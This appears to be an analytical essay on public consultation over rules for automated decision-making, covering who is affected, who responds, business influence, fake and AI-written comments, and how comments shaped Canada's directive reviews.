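### Who counts as affected

The obvious answer is everyone whose interests the rule affects. In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the philosopher Robert Goodin showed why this is hard to apply:

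1. Whom a decision affects depends on its outcome.
2. The outcome depends partly on who takes part.
3. So nobody can first identify the affected people and then let them decide.
4. The only safe course is to include everyone whom any possible outcome might affect.
5. On most questions, that is nearly everybody.

In California, for example, a list of affected people based on the adopted rules would leave out loan applicants whose files a qualified officer reviews, even though they lost the most when the agency changed its definition.

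Goodin was writing about who should have a vote, and each extra vote reduces the weight of the others. A regulator can consult more people without that effect, so it doesn't need an exact boundary. It can ask who would be better or worse off under each version of the rule it might adopt. For a rule on lending, that would include people who got loans they couldn't afford, former partners whose debts appear on someone else's file, and people who never applied because they expected the software to refuse them. A lender's list of refused applicants would miss all of these groups.

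### Why affected people seldom respond

Many people don't know that software was used in a decision about them. This is especially a problem when consulting on rules about telling people, because those who most need to be told have no reason to think the consultation concerns them.

Australia tried harder than most to reach the people affected when it consulted on automated decisions in government services, from November 2024 to January 2025. Officials wrote a plain-language summary and a short survey and had both translated into seven languages. The Attorney-General's Department's *Automated Decision-Making Reform* reports 20 survey responses from a varied group, including six people with a disability and eight from outside the cities. But only 13 of the 20 knew that agencies used such systems, and only six rated an experience of an automated decision. At least 15 of the 20 rated each listed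 safeguard very important, which doesn't help a drafter who has to choose among them.

Responding also takes more time than it is likely to be worth to any one person. California's first draft and its statement of reasons ran to 265 pages, or almost nine hours' reading at two minutes a page. Suppose a stricter rule would be worth $50 to each of a lender's 3,000 refused applicants and would cost the lender the same total, $150,000. It would make sense for the lender to pay a lawyer $10,000 to oppose the rule, but not for an applicant to spend nine hours trying to gain $50, especially since they would benefit anyway if somebody else did the work.

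Language also affects who is heard. When the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat reviewed its federal directive on automated decisions in the winter of 2024–25, it accepted audio recordings, which helps people who find writing difficult. But according to its *Consultations on the 4th Review* (2024), respondents could not save their answers in the survey, and the Secretariat strongly recommended having three documents open while completing it. The survey invited them to suggest specific edits to the text.

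Some consultations draw large numbers of responses. The law firm Freshfields (2025) reports that the European Commission received 4,324 valid submissions on a planned consumer law covering manipulative and addictive design, over 90% of them from citizens. Organised campaigns may account for some of these. But people know when they have struggled to cancel a subscription, whereas a refused applicant may never learn that a score was used in the decision.

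### Who did respond

| Consultation | What came in | Who responded |
|---|---|---|
| California, second round, 2025 | 575 pages from 70 commenters | Businesses, trade associations, and privacy and labour groups, among others |
| Colorado, August draft, 2026 | More than 60 comments | Business and consumer groups, among others |
| Netherlands, 2025 | No total published | Public bodies, foundations, companies, trade associations and academics, all unnamed |
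| Canada, from April 2022 | 20 submissions | 65% federal bodies, 25% civil society and academia, 10% other governments |
| Canada, from September 2022 | 17 written submissions | 58% federal bodies, 18% parliamentary watchdogs, 12% academia, 12% unions |
| Canada, 2024–25 | Over 60 survey responses and 200 other comments | 50 institutions: 29 federal, 8 from civil society, 7 provincial or territorial, 4 from industry, 2 universities |
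| Australia, 2024–25 | 41 submissions and 20 survey responses | The public, lawyers, computer scientists, advocacy groups, state agencies and companies |

Most of the comments came from federal departments, the organisations that Canada's directive regulates. The second 2022 report, the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), adds that officials held roundtables with the Canadian Human Rights Commission, unions and networks of public servants from disadvantaged groups, which the figures for written comments leave out. But none of the Canadian breakdowns has a category for people who were refused a benefit or a permit.

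Affected people did speak in California, but very late. Citizen Portal's *CPPA adopts automated‑decision and cybersecurity audit rules after contentious public comment* (2025), the source for the second-round figures, is an AI-generated summary of the meeting where the privacy agency's board adopted the rules. It reports that gig workers described systems that set their pay or closed their accounts. One driver, Darius Mobareke, said, "I want access to my data." The board voted 5–0 for the text at the same meeting. These workers were willing to speak, so the agency could probably have heard from them before it wrote a draft.

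Knowing who wrote what also helps. Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens removed every name from its summary, while Australia asked respondents for permission to publish. The Attorney-General's Department's *Published responses* lists 36 submissions, with personal information removed except for the names of people who agreed to give them.

### Whether business comments count for more

Businesses usually have the most to gain from commenting, and there is some evidence that their comments influence the rules. In *A Bias Towards Business?* (2006), Yackee and Yackee examined almost 1,700 comments on more than 30 US federal rules from 1994 to 2001. They recorded whether commenters wanted more or less regulation than the draft proposed, then compared this with the final rule. Agencies tended to move towards what businesses had asked for, but not towards what other commenters wanted. Businesses appeared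 to have more influence when they submitted a larger share of the comments.

Carpenter and colleagues, in *Inequality in Administrative Democracy*, studied more than 260,000 comments on rules under the Dodd-Frank Act, the US financial reform of 2010. Wealthier organisations were more likely to comment, and were more successful at changing the rules when they did. This seems to be partly because they could pay for detailed legal and technical comments.

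These findings don't prove that agencies favour business for its own sake. If a lender shows that a deadline is impossible to meet, the regulator has a good reason to change it. But a debt charity with an equally good point would do worse if it had no data to support it. Both studies cover US federal rules, and the earlier one covers mostly rules that attracted little public attention, so they are weaker evidence about a Dutch or British regulator's guidance. A regulator could reduce the problem by collecting the missing data itself. If lenders submit figures on what review costs, it can commission figures on what wrongful refusals cost applicants.

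### Fake and AI-written comments

Comments can also be faked in large numbers, under invented names or the names of real people who never wrote them. In 2017, the US Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments on its plan to repeal net neutrality, the rule that internet providers must treat all traffic equally. New York's attorney general later found that nearly 18 million were fake. Of these, a campaign funded by the broadband industry had submitted 8.5 million in favour of repeal, many under real people's names, and a 19-year-old student had submitted 7.7 million against repeal.

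In 2019 Max Weiss, a student at Harvard, used a language model to write 1,001 distinct comments on a proposed change to Idaho's Medicaid programme. They made up more than half of all the comments received, and Weiss later withdrew them. People who tried to tell them from human comments did no better than chance, and today's models write far better.

Fake comments do less damage if officials look for reasons and facts instead of counting opinions. Ten thousand messages that say "keep humans in control" add nothing to the first. The greater danger is that officials will miss the one that explains that reviewers can't correct a mistyped income. Identity checks would stop many fakes, but a reviewer who wants to describe a manager's targets has good reason to stay anonymous. The regulator could privately confirm the reviewer's identity and publish the comment without a name.

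Rejecting every comment that AI helped to write would be a mistake. A refused applicant could ask a chatbot which pages of a 142-page draft deal with reviewers, then use it to turn an account of the refusal into a comment on the relevant definition. That removes much of the work that keeps applicants from commenting. Comments should be judged on whether a real person endorses them and whether their facts are true.

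Governments are also interested in using AI to read consultation responses. The European Commission (2025) wrote in a letter that such tools could support analysis and help identify "malicious campaigns". The British government reported in 2025 that its tool, Consult, found nearly the same themes as officials in over 2,000 responses to a Scottish consultation on cosmetic procedures.

Agreement on themes is a limited test, because the most useful comment may fit no theme. Both AI and officials who group comments by hand can miss it. A regulator could test either method by adding 20 invented comments, each with one specific, relevant fact, and counting how many of those facts reach the people drafting the rule.

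### Payment, outreach and intermediaries

Paying people encourages them to take part. The paid juries in Coventry and Manchester attracted more than twelve applicants for each place. The payments totalled £18,000, a small amount for a regulator whose rule will cost businesses millions. Payment lets someone take a week off work, but it does not ensure that the organisers invite people who have been refused anything.

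Australia's 20 survey responses suggest that translation alone achieves little. The invitation also has to reach people at the right moment, which is probably when they receive a decision. Suppose the lender with 3,000 refusals a year had to include a link to the consultation in its refusal letters. If 2% of the refused applicants responded, the regulator would receive 60 responses, more than the 37 submissions Canada received in both rounds of 2022. These respondents would be angrier than the average applicant, but they would have recent experience and a letter to quote from.

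Intermediaries can speak for people who will never respond. Besides the survey, the Attorney-General's Department spoke with 46 stakeholders, including disability, social security and migration representatives and Aboriginal legal services. A legal aid lawyer, like a debt charity, sees many cases, but only those of people who sought help. The lawyer may also care more about a right of appeal, which lawyers can use, than about a clearer form.

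The California Public Utilities Commission can order utilities to reimburse consumer groups that would otherwise struggle to afford taking part in its proceedings. A group must show that it made a "substantial contribution" to the decision. This rewards useful comments over long ones, but groups have to spend the money first and may not get it back. The commission also has to decide which groups influenced which parts of its decision.

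### How to trace influence

Anyone can attempt this with the published documents:

1. Collect every version of the text, including any that existed before the consultation.
2. List the requests, with dates and names, including those that got nowhere.
3. Match the requests to the edits.
4. Read the reasons the rule-maker gave for each edit.
5. Look for other causes, such as a new law, pressure from ministers or a plan the rule-maker already had.

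The list in the second step needs to include refused requests, because otherwise whoever makes the most requests will seem to have the most influence. Suppose business groups make 200 requests and the regulator grants 30, while charities make 20 and it grants 6. The regulator granted five times as many requests from businesses, but it granted a charity's request twice as often (30% against 15%). The number of requests granted is the better guide to who shaped the text, and the percentage granted is the better guide to how the regulator treated each side's requests.

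A match between a comment letter and the final rule is better evidence of influence if the wording is unusual. Many people might suggest adding "training", so finding that word in the rule proves little. An odd phrase that appears first in one letter and then in the rule probably came from the letter, but the regulator may have wanted the change anyway and only borrowed the words. Several causes can also work together, as they probably did in California, where businesses and the governor pushed in the same direction and cost estimates supported them.

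Comparing drafts of a rule can miss some of the influence on it. A charity's comments may persuade a regulator to keep a clause that businesses wanted removed. A regulator may also leave a strict clause out of its first draft because it expects businesses to object. Neither appears as a change between drafts, so this method tends to understate the influence of people who defend a text and of people whose objections the regulator expects.

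### Canada's third review

Canada's reviews are well suited to tracing whether comments changed the rule, because the Secretariat published its proposals, the comments it received and its planned responses. It hadn't always been so open. According to openparliament.ca, when reviews were still due every six months, a witness told a parliamentary committee that the public was waiting for one promised the year before.

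The clearest example of respondents changing the rule concerns the influence threshold. In April 2022, officials proposed to cover any system used to "support" or make an administrative decision. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's first-round report, *3rd Review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2022), says that most respondents liked the idea but wanted to know what "support" meant, and some feared that it would cover far too much. Officials replaced the word, and the text the Government of Canada adopted in April 2023 covers systems that make a decision "or a related assessment about a client". The draft, the objection, the stated reason and the final wording are consistent with one another, so the respondents very probably caused the change. Some had suggested "evaluate" instead, but the wording adopted seems to have been the officials' own.

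The extension of the directive to decisions about public servants, such as hiring, is an example of a misleading match between consultation responses and the final text. Most respondents welcomed the extension in the second round, and it appeared in the final text. But it was already in the report that officials had written for the consultation, so the consultation may have kept the change in the text but didn't introduce it. Bitar, Hall and Deshaies report in *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision-Making 3rd Review* that ministers' offices, academics and journalists had complained about the narrow scope, and that news of AI in government hiring had added to the pressure.

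| What respondents raised in 2022 | What officials said they would do | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| "Supporting" a decision is unclear | Change the wording and write guidance | New wording in April 2023; guidance in June 2024 |
| Departments need time to comply | Allow 6 months for new systems and 12 for existing ones | Both periods in the 2023 text |
| Explanations should say how to challenge a decision | Add this to the requirements | In the 2023 text, "where appropriate" |
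| Outside experts' reviews of systems need clearer guidance | Write a guide | Published in January 2025 |
| The public needs an open, standard way to take part | List more groups in the impact questionnaire, encourage consultation and develop a standard process for reviews | Respondents asked for early public involvement again in 2024–25 |

The request about challenging decisions probably did the most for the people affected. Respondents pointed out that a person needs to know what they can do about a decision as well as the reasons for it, and officials added a sentence to that effect. The request for extra time for departments also succeeded, although the Secretariat noted that it had not been common in the feedback. Officials had an obvious interest in keeping departments willing to comply.

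Officials did much less in response to the request for public participation. Respondents wanted the processes for reviewing the policy and designing systems to be open, including to Indigenous groups and others whom automated decisions might affect. Officials added names to a list of groups that a department could say it had consulted. This makes it easier to record a consultation but doesn't require one.

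### Human involvement and the fourth review

Respondents in 2022 also stressed human oversight when automation affects public servants. The Secretariat's response was to involve the government's human resources office, add unions to the questionnaire's list and make departments aware that the directive might apply, but it offered no change to the reviewer's duties. Bitar and colleagues had warned in the same review that automation bias could interfere with human involvement, yet none of their recommendations dealt with it.

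The fourth review proposed new wording on human involvement, but as a minor edit and not among the seven topics on which officials asked for views, according to the Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *4th review of the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2024). For lower-impact systems, the edit made explicit that people take part in quality assurance and can override decisions. The overview also said these people are notified when the system produces undesirable outputs, but the Government of Canada's full draft text left this out, so a respondent who read only the overview could have approved of a safeguard that wasn't in the draft.

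AIGS Canada's *AIGS weighs in on the Directive on Automated Decision-Making* (2025), a submission from a Canadian AI safety group, asked for stronger human oversight. Officials had already published the new wording on overrides when the survey opened, so requests like this one did not prompt it, though a comparison of only the 2023 text with a later one might suggest they did. The Treasury Board of Canada Secretariat's *Quatrième examen de la Directive sur la prise de décision automatisée* (2025), which summarizes the responses, does not list stronger human involvement as a request, so there is no official reason for accepting or refusing it.

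The change that came closest to affecting reviewers was about training. Respondents wanted the people who design, run and maintain systems to learn about human rights and inclusion. Officials said they had updated the training requirement for the two highest impact levels to cover the system's effects on privacy, fairness and human rights. The November draft did not include this requirement, so the consultation probably led to the change. A better-trained reviewer may recognise discrimination more often, though the experiments with hiring and banking professionals suggest knowing about bias is not enough to prevent it.

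Another proposal shows how hard it can be to tell why officials dropped an idea, even with good records. Officials had suggested that departments submit a summary of how they met the directive's requirements, and that the Secretariat publish an annual overview. Some respondents doubted that publication would improve compliance, and officials dropped both ideas. But the Secretariat had also concluded internally that the government's chief information officer had no power to monitor compliance, and either objection could have been enough. Respondents broadly agreed that accountability needed strengthening, and on that point officials issued guidance and revised the reporting requirements.

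The amended directive came out on 24 June 2025. The Government of Canada's *Progress on AI in government* lists the main improvements as transparency, senior officials' accountability, testing and monitoring, and consistency with other policies, but does not list human involvement. The rule that a person must make the final decision at the two highest levels has stayed in place through every review, and no consultation has led to a minimum review time, protection from targets or a test of how many errors reviewers catch.

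The public did not get a permanent way to take part either. The Secretariat's page *Treasury Board Directive on Automated Decision Making* describes the fourth review as a "targeted consultation". It held five sessions, with academics, unions, civil society, public servants and industry. Many respondents again asked for the public to be involved from the earliest stages of a system. Officials added questions about this to the impact questionnaire. They left for later a duty to consult clients before using a system, along with independent review of systems and the questionnaire's scoring.

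Respondents in both reviews were most successful when they asked for clearer wording or more guidance. Officials postponed the requests that would have given outsiders a firm role, perhaps because departments were already worried about their workload. Under the Government of Canada's current questionnaire, a department that automates benefit decisions without first consulting claimants still loses only a few points.
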